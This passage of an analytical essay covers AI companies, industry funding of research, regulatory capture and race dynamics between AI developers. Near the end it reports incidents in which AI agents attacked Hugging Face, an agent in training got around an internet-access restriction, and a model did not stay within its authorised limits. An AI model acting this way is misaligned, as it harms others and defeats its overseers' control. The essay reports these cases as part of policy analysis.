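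The political effect of oil wealth seems to depend heavily on whether a country was already democratic when it found oil. Norway had been a stable democracy with competent officials for decades by then. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. This is somewhat encouraging for democracies that are about to get rich from AI, but oil never replaced Norway's workers. Norwegians still pay most of the taxes and serve in the army, so Norway shows that a democracy can handle a large unearned income, but not what happens when the state hardly needs its citizens.

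Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of two dictatorships fits the theory better. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources. Child deaths per 1,000 births fell from 159 in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share the wealth when they face a credible threat of revolt, as Oman's did. So Omanis had leverage even though the sultan could manage without their taxes. Drago and Laine accept this but doubt that a revolt could threaten a government with AI surveillance and armed drones.

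Political scientists disagree about how strong the resource curse is. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and reported in 2011 that oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that the curse does appear in the data from about 1980, after many governments had taken over their oil industries and started keeping more of the profits. If they are right, it matters who owns the resource. Private companies own most advanced AI. If a government can't tax them, it gets no easy income from AI, and its citizens have more to fear from the companies' power than from a rich and indifferent state.

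### Being needed and having power

These theories have a lot in common with the structural view. Lovely, the socialist writer, also says that workers can bargain only because somebody needs them, and Drago and Laine's claim that material incentives shape societies in the long run resembles a Marxist one. The main difference is in how they judge present institutions. Kulveit and colleagues call today's economies and states "fairly aligned" with what people want, though they set aside whether these systems are just. Drago and Laine say that capitalism and democracy have produced more value than any other systems. They see the danger as a break with a broadly good arrangement.

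A structural critic would ask who has benefited from being needed. Plantation owners in the American South depended completely on enslaved workers, and controlled them with patrols and whips. In Nairobi, Meta needed people to train its AI systems, but it didn't need Grace or her thousand colleagues in particular. Being needed gives people power only when they can withhold their work without being beaten, starved or replaced, which usually also takes laws and organisation.

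Some people have also already lived through something like the intelligence curse. In *Golden Gulag* (2007), the geographer Ruth Wilson Gilmore argued that California greatly expanded its prisons partly in response to workers its economy no longer employed, many of whom were Black or Latino. If she is right, a state may imprison people it has little use for, not just neglect them, and race helps determine whom it imprisons.

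Race explains very little in any of the three accounts. Class plays a large part in Drago and Laine's account, which also warns of a global caste system based on country of birth. Kulveit and colleagues mention legal discrimination as an example of harm done by culture, but their concern is harm to humanity as a whole. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who co-wrote the study of research abstracts discussed earlier, comes closer to joining AI ethics and AI safety. Jedlička explains that in Kasirzadeh's account, surveillance, rights violations, manipulation and economic instability accumulate until society collapses. AI ethics researchers already study most of these harms.

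The three accounts also treat companies differently. Kulveit and colleagues see a company mostly as a setting in which competition pushes whoever is in charge towards automation. Davidson and his co-authors worry about particular executives and officials. Drago and Laine are somewhere in between. They expect AI companies to respond to incentives, but also to charge the rest of the economy for access and try to take it over. The AI Now Institute describes cloud companies in a similar way. However, Drago and Laine want to keep markets and have many more people own a piece of the AI economy, whereas many structural critics want the public to decide what the companies build.

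Rich democracies spend heavily on pensioners, partly because pensioners vote, even though most do little paid work. This seems to count against the view that people have leverage only when they are needed. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that these states still need everyone else, and that workers support pensions because they expect to grow old.

Former mining and factory towns would be a harder test, since many of their residents lost their economic value but kept the vote. Drago and Laine's fears would look better founded if schools and clinics there declined along with local tax receipts, whatever people voted for. If Black towns lost far more than White towns with the same fall in receipts, the structural account would explain something that Drago and Laine's account leaves out.

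## Working with AI companies or opposing them

AI companies still need skilled people, and some of those who fear what the companies are building have tried to use that need to influence them. They take jobs in the laboratories, fund them or sit on their boards. Others think this mostly improves the companies' reputations and quiets their critics, and would rather oppose them from outside through journalism, lawsuits, unions and laws.

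### What insiders hope to do

People inside an AI company can see things that outsiders can't, such as how millions of people use its chatbot and how a model performs in tests months before release. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reports on interviews with experts in both AI safety and AI ethics. One of them, a policy manager at a non-profit, warned that companies also have business reasons to make their models look robust, so outsiders who rely on company research may get a flattering picture.

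Leading companies can also set standards that rivals copy. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which promised stricter safeguards as its models became more dangerous. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, though no law required any of them to do so.

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, made the boldest attempt to gain a say in an AI company's decisions. In 2017 it gave OpenAI, then a non-profit, $30 million over three years, and its director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017) explains that it expected the grant to do more good through the partnership than through the work the money paid for. It argues that if AI transformed the world within twenty years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than groups that worked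 only on safety.

This is expected-value reasoning. If one developer accounts for 100 units of risk and another for one unit, cutting the first developer's risk by 1% does twice as much good as cutting the second's by half. But the partnership can also do net harm if it helps the first developer grow faster or look safer than it is. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that OpenAI was getting something other than money, namely the endorsement of a leading funder of AI safety. Open Philanthropy also disclosed that Karnofsky lived with Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic, where Karnofsky now works.

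Open Philanthropy planned to judge the grant by whether OpenAI had become a significant force for reducing risk, or whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was helping it become one. A commenter in the forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* said that Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but that it is hard to show what a board member changed.

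OpenAI's board faced a clearer test in November 2023, after Karnofsky had left. Its members now included Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy. The board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back within five days. The board had the legal power to remove him, but it couldn't run the company without its staff and its main investor. However, the directors had barely explained their decision, and they might have won if they had first persuaded some of the staff.

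### Money, data and goodwill

Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee who now heads the messaging service Signal, made one of the best-known arguments against such closeness. In *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021), she argues that recent advances in AI came mainly from concentrated data and computing power, so universities that want to study AI depend on the few companies that own both. She compares this with the Cold War, when the US military shaped academic research and punished dissenters. Her criticism applies to AI ethics as well as AI safety, and she accuses companies of funding their "weakest critics", often AI ethics bodies that accept the industry's present form.

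Company funding can shift the balance of published research in a field without changing any researcher's views. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes "industrial selection", in which a company funds researchers whose views already suit it and then leaves them alone. Suppose 100 researchers study why false news spreads. Half blame users, half blame the platform's design, and each publishes one paper a year. If a company funds 30 of those who blame users, and the grants double their output, the field will publish 80 papers a year blaming users and 50 blaming the design, even if all 100 researchers are honest.

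Companies that control the data can also influence the standard of proof. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that Meta's researchers used a lenient threshold of 10% when they looked for benefits to well-being. A study of the 2020 American election, on which Meta collaborated, was stricter about possible harms. It found that people who left the platform voted for Trump 2.6% less, and chance alone would produce a difference this large only 1.5% of the time (the p-value). After the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested, the p-value rose to 7.6%, and they called the effect not significant, although it would have passed the test Meta used for benefits. The correction is good practice, but it should apply to benefits too.

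Dependence on a company's goodwill is hard to measure, but a researcher who needs early access to its next model has a reason not to embarrass it. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published in Transformer, argues that years of private meetings with executives and officials left AI safety without a public following, and that industry lobbyists and populists filled the gap. A protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew a couple of hundred people at most.

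### How much company money there is

In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) tried to measure academics' financial dependence on large technology companies. They checked whether tenure-track computer scientists at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto had ever received a grant or award from any of 14 such companies. Of the 33 who had published on AI ethics since 2015 and whose funding they could trace, 19 (58%) had. When they also counted past jobs and support during graduate training, the number rose to 32 of 33.

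The companies don't seem to have favoured ethicists, since the share with a company grant or award was also 58% among all the AI researchers whose funding Abdalla and Abdalla could trace. Another 16 ethics researchers had published too little about their funding to classify, so the true share of ethics researchers with company funding could be anywhere from 39% to 71%. The study counted a single small award the same as decades of support, and it didn't compare what funded and unfunded people wrote. Abdalla and Abdalla compare the companies to the tobacco industry, but say they can't prove that technology companies intend to influence academics. Tobacco companies' intentions became clear only when lawsuits exposed their documents.

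A larger study, *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025), found a much lower figure using funding acknowledgements in 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Companies funded about 10% of the papers published between 2018 and 2022, while public and non-profit bodies funded 51%. The companies' share peaked at 11% in 2020 and fell to 9% by 2022.

The first study counts researchers and the second counts papers, so a professor with one Google grant and twenty papers counts fully in the first, but perhaps only one of her papers counts in the second. Acknowledgements can also miss work by companies' salaried employees. According to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), corporate research concentrates on work done before a system is released, such as alignment and testing, and pays less attention to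 bias in systems already in use. Company influence may therefore help parts of AI safety grow faster than AI ethics.

Both datasets end by 2022, and donors have since put far more money into AI safety. The figures below for safety funders come from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which warns that many are best guesses. The figures for Humanity AI, a coalition that supports much of the work closest to AI ethics, come from the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*.

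| Funder | Amount | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million in 2025, about $1 billion expected in 2026 | Mainly Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nothing in 2025, $250 million expected in 2026 | A large stake in OpenAI |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million in 2025, $64 million in 2026 | Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, joined in 2026 by Moskovitz |
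| Humanity AI | $500 million over five years | Ten American foundations |

AI safety therefore depends heavily on a few people, several of whom have invested in AI companies. Tallinn led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake, worth about $500 million, into a non-profit vehicle in 2025, partly to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". In October 2026 Coefficient said that by default it would give all its shares in AI companies it invests in to the Against Malaria Foundation.

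These steps reduce the funders' financial interest in the companies, but much more money is coming from the companies' own founders and staff. Anthropic has gone public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* values its seven founders' pledge to give away 80% of their shares at $112 billion. If the share price fell by 10%, the pledge would lose about $11 billion, eleven times what Coefficient expects to give this year. A charity that hopes for some of this money has a reason not to campaign for a law that would stop Anthropic from training new models, even if no donor mentions the law. The charity could refuse the money, like the Astralis Foundation, another AI safety funder, which takes nothing from the major AI companies or their employees.

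AI ethics has less money but is more independent of the companies. According to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, Humanity AI's pledge averages $100 million a year, and its first grants, worth over $18 million, included $500,000 for the AI Now Institute. The field's independence is partial, because one of Humanity AI's ten foundations is Mozilla, which has long depended on Google's payments for search traffic.

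In *Closing the Gap*, Leclerc observes that the complaint that concern about extinction distracts from present harms is also a good pitch to progressive foundations, and that calling ethics work technically weak appeals to funders of AI safety. This appeal to funders is a reason to check both claims carefully, but it doesn't make either of them false.

### What happened when insiders disagreed

In 2020 Timnit Gebru was co-leading Google's team on AI ethics when managers told her to withdraw the "Stochastic Parrots" paper or take the Google employees' names off it. She asked who had objected and why, and said she would agree on a date to leave if Google wouldn't meet her conditions. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says Google fired her, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe it the same way. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the paper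 ignored relevant work and its authors had allowed too little time for review. Early in 2021 Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader and a co-author of the paper, accusing her of moving confidential files out of the company.

Whether or not Gebru resigned, Google wouldn't let its experts publish criticism of a technology it was investing in under its name. Companies do allow some critical work. Gebru was at Microsoft Research when she co-wrote *Gender Shades*, which exposed bias in Microsoft's software, and the company then improved the software. Microsoft could fix that fault and keep selling the product, but "Stochastic Parrots" questioned whether companies should be building ever-larger language models at all, an objection that Google couldn't resolve by releasing a new version.

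In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors. A company loses less by pausing when it is far ahead, so Anthropic gave up the pledge in the situation where it would have constrained the company most, when competitors are close. The obvious defence is that a pause in that situation gives the lead to a less careful company.

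The change shows that a company can withdraw a promise that no outsider can enforce. Safety staff may still have had some influence, since Anthropic paused some of its riskier training that summer. The new policy also requires risk reports. If these reveal dangers that Anthropic would rather not discuss, and it acts on them, the policy will still constrain the company to some degree.

Employees can also pressure their employers together. In July 2026, AI company employees published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. In September, Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and committed Anthropic to having outside evaluators work inside the company. Altman promised that OpenAI would match this, according to the news agency ANI. The similar titles suggest that the employees had some influence, but the hacking incidents that summer gave both executives other reasons to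 act. These promises will be worth more if the evaluators can publish what they find without the companies' permission.

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026. NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested, meaning before he fully owned his shares. His warning about extinction therefore cost him money, which is good evidence that he was sincere but not that his estimate of the danger was right. Nor is it evidence that he will achieve more outside the company, where he can speak freely but can no longer observe the next model, than he could have inside.

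### Do warnings of extinction help companies write the rules?

Regulatory capture is the shaping of rules by the industry they are meant to restrain. Critics have accused Anthropic of using safety and regulation to consolidate power and raise its valuation, as Albergotti (2025), in *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI’s economic impact*, reports. If warnings of extinction are mainly a tool for capture, the lobbying record should show several things:

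- Companies that give the warnings should support binding rules for powerful models, especially expensive ones that small rivals can't afford to follow.
- They should still support such rules when a bill is close to becoming law.
- Political money from large AI companies and their leaders should mostly help politicians who want those rules.

Altman's testimony to the US Senate in May 2023 fits the first prediction, because he proposed that the government license the most powerful models. A better test was SB 1047, a 2024 California bill aimed at catastrophic harm from the largest models. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had signed the statement on extinction risk. Yet OpenAI and Google opposed the bill, as did Meta, and OpenAI said that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then wrote that the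 bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

This is strong evidence against the simplest form of the capture claim. A more careful critic could say that companies support rules in general because doing so makes them look responsible, but oppose any that would soon bind them. That describes OpenAI in 2024 quite well, but Anthropic less so, since it lobbied in 2025 against a proposed moratorium on state AI laws.

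OpenAI has since changed its position, and in September 2026 it called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. A capture theorist would note that OpenAI can now afford to comply more easily than a start-up can, and that one national law might replace stricter state laws. But OpenAI had also just been through the Hugging Face attack, which would give any company a reason to accept regulation. Capture would look like the more likely motive if OpenAI backed rules that overrode state laws and fell hardest on newcomers, then opposed any that made it liable for damage.

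The election money fits the third prediction poorly. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, which can raise unlimited sums to influence American elections. Its backers include venture capitalists and AI executives, among them OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. By spring 2026 it had reported raising more than $75 million and claimed to have raised $140 million. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill. If the industry as a whole wanted to use fear of extinction to get rules passed, it would be odd for its leaders to fund attacks on a politician trying to pass them.

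Leclerc reports that Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI regulation. The donation could still be self-interested, because Anthropic sells itself as the careful company and already does some of what new laws might require. It is also only a seventh of what Leading the Future, which favours weaker rules, claims to have raised.

Regulatory capture may matter more after a law passes, when an agency has to decide which tests a model must pass. Many of the people who can design those tests have worked for AI companies, hope to, or take grants from people who own shares in them. The agency could reduce its dependence by paying enough to keep its own engineers and by publishing every change that companies request, noting which ones it accepts.

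## Why AI developers race: coordination failure or capitalism

The heads of several AI companies have signed a statement that AI could cause human extinction, yet their companies keep building more powerful AI. Many people in AI safety explain this as a coordination failure, where each party acts reasonably for itself and all end up worse off. On this account, a company that slowed down alone would only let a competitor take the lead. Many structural critics think that the companies race because their investors expect to get rich, and that different owners would behave differently.

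### Meditations on Moloch

Rationalists, an online community with a long-standing interest in AI, often call coordination failure "Moloch", after *Meditations on Moloch*, a 2014 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who took the name from a poem by Allen Ginsberg. Alexander asks who keeps a system going when everybody hates it. He imagines a country with two rules. Everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must help kill anyone who breaks either rule. All the citizens would like to stop, but the others would kill whoever stopped first.

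Alexander's real examples are milder. A clothing manufacturer might like to pay better wages, but a cheaper rival would then take his customers. Countries buy missiles that none would need if no country had them. In each case a competitor can get ahead by sacrificing something that everyone values. The rest have to copy him or drop out, and afterwards nobody is ahead and the valued thing is gone. Alexander considers capitalism a big part of Moloch but not the whole, because scientists, armies and politicians fall into the same traps. He also thinks greed is the wrong explanation for what capitalists do under heavy competition, and suspects Marx understood this better than many who summarise Marx's work.

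Alexander argues that life isn't worse because companies still have to please workers and customers, bodies can stand only so much, and there is usually some wealth to spare. People can also coordinate, through laws or by shunning cheats. He expects technology to weaken these restraints. Once a coffee plantation can buy a robot that picks coffee, for example, it no longer has to offer wages that somebody will accept. He hopes for a superintelligent AI that shares human values and permanently suppresses all competition. That would concentrate power far more than the coups that worry Davidson and his co-authors.

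The blog post *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander seems to assume people are completely selfish, and that making them only 95% selfish might be enough to avoid his conclusion. For instance, scientists who admire careful statistics can raise their field's standards just by praising colleagues who use them. This works because a careful scientist loses little while waiting for others to follow, but an AI company that expects the winner to take everything may not be willing to wait.

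### A race in numbers

A researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute responded in *Moloch* that the institute might study Alexander's idea academically. Three of its researchers had already modelled one such trap in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013), in which n teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

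A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. Enmity, e, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Another parameter, μ, sets how much capability matters, and when it is large, skimping on safety rarely changes who wins.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing, so the cut brings a gain of εse/μ. But the cut also makes a victory more dangerous. The team wins with probability 1/n, so this costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain and the cost are equal, which happens at

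s = μ / (en)

The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en) when μ is below en, and zero otherwise. Armstrong and colleagues also derive formulas for teams that know more. With μ = 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
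| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Halving enmity makes the race much safer, and so does having fewer teams. Surprisingly, the race is always safest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. Two bitter enemies without this knowledge each choose a safety level of s = 0.5. If each learns its own capability, a team with capability c chooses s = c/2. The most capable team possible is then only as careful as it would have been without knowing, and weaker teams take more risks to make up for their weakness.

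When all teams have full information, the leader only has to keep the second team from overtaking it, so its safety level equals its lead divided by e. For bitter enemies (e = 1), a lead of 0.6 allows a safety level of 0.6, while a lead of 0.1 allows only 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster. With two teams the average lead is one third, which gives the 67% average chance of disaster.

Anthropic no longer promises to pause when rivals are close, which looks a bit like this case. Developers can also see from published test scores how close their rivals are, which may be a reason for caution about publishing the scores. It is not a reason to hide safety measures, because the model leaves out the possibility that teams could inspect each other's precautions and make a deal based on what they find.

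Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries, and merging teams into joint projects, although mergers would conflict with competition policy. They also suggest directing research towards methods where carelessness saves little time. Their model takes n, e and μ as given, so it doesn't explain why there are five teams rather than two, or why they mind losing so much.

### Where the enmity comes from

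The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang said in 2021 that "most fears about AI are best understood as fears about capitalism." The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders quote him in an August 2026 essay, *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*. They ask readers to imagine an AI assistant that could give a doctor more time with each patient. Her managers could instead use it to give her five times as many patients and lay off four of her colleagues. The technology is the same in both cases, and market incentives decide which happens.

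They make the same argument about the pace of AI. Companies choose to keep retraining models at the largest possible scale, and to run them on every web search, because of what they and their investors hope to earn, not because the technology requires it.

In the model's terms, a company's owners might value their own safe victory at 100, a rival's safe victory at 10, because their shares would then be worth little, and a disaster at 0. Their enmity is (100 − 10)/100, or 0.9. Most people mainly want AI that works, so they might value a rival's safe victory at 95, which makes their enmity 0.05. With five ignorant teams and μ = 1, disaster happens 78% of the time if the teams have the owners' enmity and never if they have the public's. Limited liability makes the owners' enmity worse, because shareholders can lose only what they put in, and so purely as an investment, the company's bankruptcy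 is about as bad for them as the end of the world.

*Can Humanity Survive AI?*, Lovely's (2024) cover story for Jacobin, described how investors had changed the companies. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic began as independent organisations with a mission. By the time he wrote, Google owned DeepMind, Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI, and Anthropic had taken up to $6 billion from Google and Amazon. DeepMind's founders reportedly tried to break away in 2017 because they worried about what Google would do with their inventions. They stayed after Google raised their pay.

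A developer at a leading laboratory told Lovely that its leaders wanted profit mainly as a way to raise funds, since they expected AI to make money unnecessary. But investors then pushed them to seek profit, the developer said. OpenAI's staff also had money at stake when they threatened to leave over Altman's dismissal in 2023, because the dismissal had disrupted a planned sale of employees' shares that valued the company at $86 billion.

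Some of Lovely's evidence suggests that investors aren't the only cause of the race. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, thinks superintelligent AI is "just the next step in evolution", and the AI pioneer Richard Sutton calls creating it potentially the greatest intellectual achievement of all time. People with these views might race even if there were no money in it. But they need enormous amounts of computing power, and investors decide which of them get it.

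Socialists are not the only people who hold this view. Markus Anderljung of GovAI, an AI safety think tank, told Lovely that anyone who worries about capitalism today should worry more about an economy run by AI systems trained to maximise profit. In *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, Lovely concludes that the dispute between AI ethics and AI safety hides a more important one between people who want to make AI more profitable and people who want to make it more human. Jacobin's review of his later book *Obsolete* notes his point that AI companies have been remarkably candid about wanting to replace human workers.

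Alexander could accept nearly all of this and say that investors are trapped too, because a fund that refuses to back a reckless laboratory earns less than one that invests, and its clients leave. Calling the trap "capitalism" adds to the explanation only if other economic systems would have avoided it, or if capitalists race even when nothing forces them to.

### Racing without capitalists, and declining to race

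The Soviet Union raced the United States even though it had no shareholders. It built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads, and in 1980 it spent a larger share of its economy on research and development than the United States did. State ownership evidently did not make dangerous research safe. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people.

Competition with a capitalist rival is a poor explanation for the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme. The United States gave up its own offensive programme in 1969, without waiting for a deal. In 1972 both countries signed a treaty banning such weapons, and the Soviet Union then secretly expanded its programme. Some Soviet officials seem to have believed that the Americans were cheating as well, and the treaty gave neither side a way to check.

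The same episode counts against the view that the trap is universal. The Americans dropped out while a hostile power stayed in, and they suffered no disaster. Sweden also gave up a well-advanced plan for nuclear weapons in the 1960s. States can evidently decline a dangerous technology when they don't think they need it. But the Americans already had nuclear weapons, and the Swedes could hope for American protection. A government that expects AI to determine who dominates the world would find it much harder to give it up.

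China is a poor test of what AI would look like without capitalism, because most of its leading developers are privately owned companies, even though the state sets priorities and directs some investment. Schneier and Sanders argue that different incentives have at least produced different AI. Chinese developers train smaller, cheaper models that can run on older chips, and give them away, perhaps partly to spread Chinese influence. They are still racing, but more for users than for record performance. This suggests that developers can race without Silicon Valley's investors, and that a government can add to the pressure instead of relieving it.

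The Soviet and Chinese examples show that a race can happen without capitalism, but capitalism could still make one faster. An investor who bets billions on data centres can keep the returns if they pay off, while an official who orders the same data centres gains little if they succeed and may lose her job if they fail.

Schneier and Sanders's best example of another path is Apertus, a language model from Swiss public institutions. Its developers used an existing public supercomputer, hydroelectric power, and data they had checked was licensed for AI training. Switzerland got a usable model without being forced to race, but Apertus is much less capable than the leading commercial models. The example shows that a country can stay out of the race, which Alexander never denied. It doesn't show how a public laboratory would behave if it were trying to win.

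Companies under the same pressure have also behaved differently from one another. Lovely mentions a paper in which Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, praised Anthropic for avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release seemed to have set off. Google seemed trapped by competition when it declared a "code red" and rushed out its chatbot Bard, which some employees called "a pathological liar". But when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, no large rival had a comparable product on the market. OpenAI may have feared that another company was about to launch one. If not, it chose to start a race while already in the lead, which the capitalist account explains better.

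### When a state would gain by stopping

Coordination failure is often cited as the reason a ban on superintelligence can't work. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on developing it until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. The American Enterprise Institute answered that if America stopped alone, China would gain an enormous advantage, and cited Alibaba's plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that a ban could nevertheless be in each country's own interest. Two of them are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, and the paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

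Roussel and colleagues model two states that each either pause or race. Racing gives a state a better chance of winning, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. If the winner takes everything, a safe win is worth 1, a safe defeat is worth 0, and a catastrophe costs both states C. The bitter enemies in Armstrong and colleagues' model effectively have C = 0, since they think losing is as bad as disaster. Roussel and colleagues let C rise above 1 because extinction could be much worse than losing.

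Two equally capable states that are fairly sure superintelligence is possible then face three situations, going by the model's formulas:

- If C is below about 1.6, each does better by racing whatever the other does.
- If C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each wants to pause if the other pauses and race if the other races, so the outcome depends on trust.
- If C is above about 8.9, each does better by pausing even if the other races.

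When winning brings only 70% of the advantage, the two limits fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. More doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence also lowers them. If C is 2 and one state is well ahead, the leader will pause whatever the laggard does, but the laggard will race either way because it sees a chance to overtake. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion".

Under the formulas, pausing is the better choice for anyone who thinks extinction is at least nine times as bad as victory is good, as most people surely would. So the argument depends mainly on whether governments believe the 15%. Roussel and colleagues cite summits, polls and new safety institutes as signs that governments increasingly take the danger seriously. But opening an institute is a much smaller sacrifice for a government than giving up a technology that might win a war. The model also measures the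 speed a state gains by racing in the same units as the safety it gives up, which leaves out governments that believe they can race quickly and almost safely.

The model treats each state as one person with one set of interests, which its creators acknowledge is a simplification. Structural critics would challenge this assumption first. If a party's donors own AI shares, its leaders may lose more from a pause than their voters would. The cost C falls on everyone, whereas much of the prize goes to a few people who can afford to lobby.

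### The pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026 companies paused some of their AI work, at least briefly, which they can't do according to the theory of the trap. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra*. Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training for several weeks. In late September, according to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI stopped all other training, evaluation and running of its most capable models with tools after an agent in training got around a restriction on internet access. It also shelved the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which Reuters reported had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

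No agreement required OpenAI's rivals to wait. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. Investors didn't obviously punish OpenAI for stopping. On 29 September Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the company was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. OpenAI had not necessarily secured that money, and a few days is too short to judge. But this is some evidence that a leading company can stop for a while and survive.

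Believers in the trap can point out how short and partial the summer's pauses were. Six days after OpenAI restarted its largest training run, it began to release GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful product. They can also cite Amodei's essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei wanted companies to admit outside evaluators, the industry to coordinate its pace, and countries to cooperate, but he committed Anthropic only to admitting evaluators. A company in a coordination failure would do the same, since it can admit evaluators without losing much ground but can't slow the industry by itself. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the industry as a whole had no need to slow down.

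Structural critics can read the same events as ordinary business. A company can't sell agents that break into other people's computers, and by September OpenAI also faced a Senate investigation. Pausing to repair a product protects its value, as when a carmaker stops production over faulty brakes. Ten days after Amodei called for a slower pace, his company, Anthropic, released a new flagship model. It has since gone public, so its managers now have to explain any long pause to shareholders.

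I don't think the pauses strongly favour either account. They count against the cruder versions of both, because companies can sometimes stop on their own and the profit motive doesn't always push them to go faster.

### What would separate the accounts

A company with a long, secure lead would provide a good test of the two explanations. Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts that it would slow down and take more care, because it could still win. If its investors want growth for its own sake, it would keep going at full speed. It is hard to know whether a company believes its lead is secure, so internal documents would be better evidence than press statements.

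A binding agreement with reliable inspections would test the coordination account more directly. If companies race mainly because they fear being overtaken, they should welcome a limit that also holds their competitors back, even if all of them lose sales. If they oppose it or spend money looking for loopholes, that fear was not their main motive. A public laboratory competing at the frontier would provide another test. If it cut as many corners as its private rivals, changing who owns the companies would look much less promising.

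People who blame coordination failure want agreements, inspections and ways to build trust. Schneier and Sanders instead want companies to pay for the energy they use and the environmental damage they do, higher taxes on profits, stronger antitrust enforcement, and a legal duty to people other than the majority shareholders. They think popular proposals such as a research pause overlook the social causes, and that China's success with open models shows that pledges to scale back would be futile. But pledges would be futile for that reason only if others kept racing, which is the coordination problem. Their own reforms could face the same problem if only one country adopted them.

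The remedies work better together than apart. Suppose two companies with μ = 1 agree on total safety, and both value winning at 100, losing safely at 10 and disaster at 0, as the owners did earlier. A company that keeps the agreement has an expected value of 55. If it secretly cuts safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 59.5%, and its expected value rises to 57.6 despite the added danger. A fine of 3 would deter it if inspectors always caught cheats, but if they caught only one in ten, the fine would have to exceed 26, more than a quarter of the value of winning.

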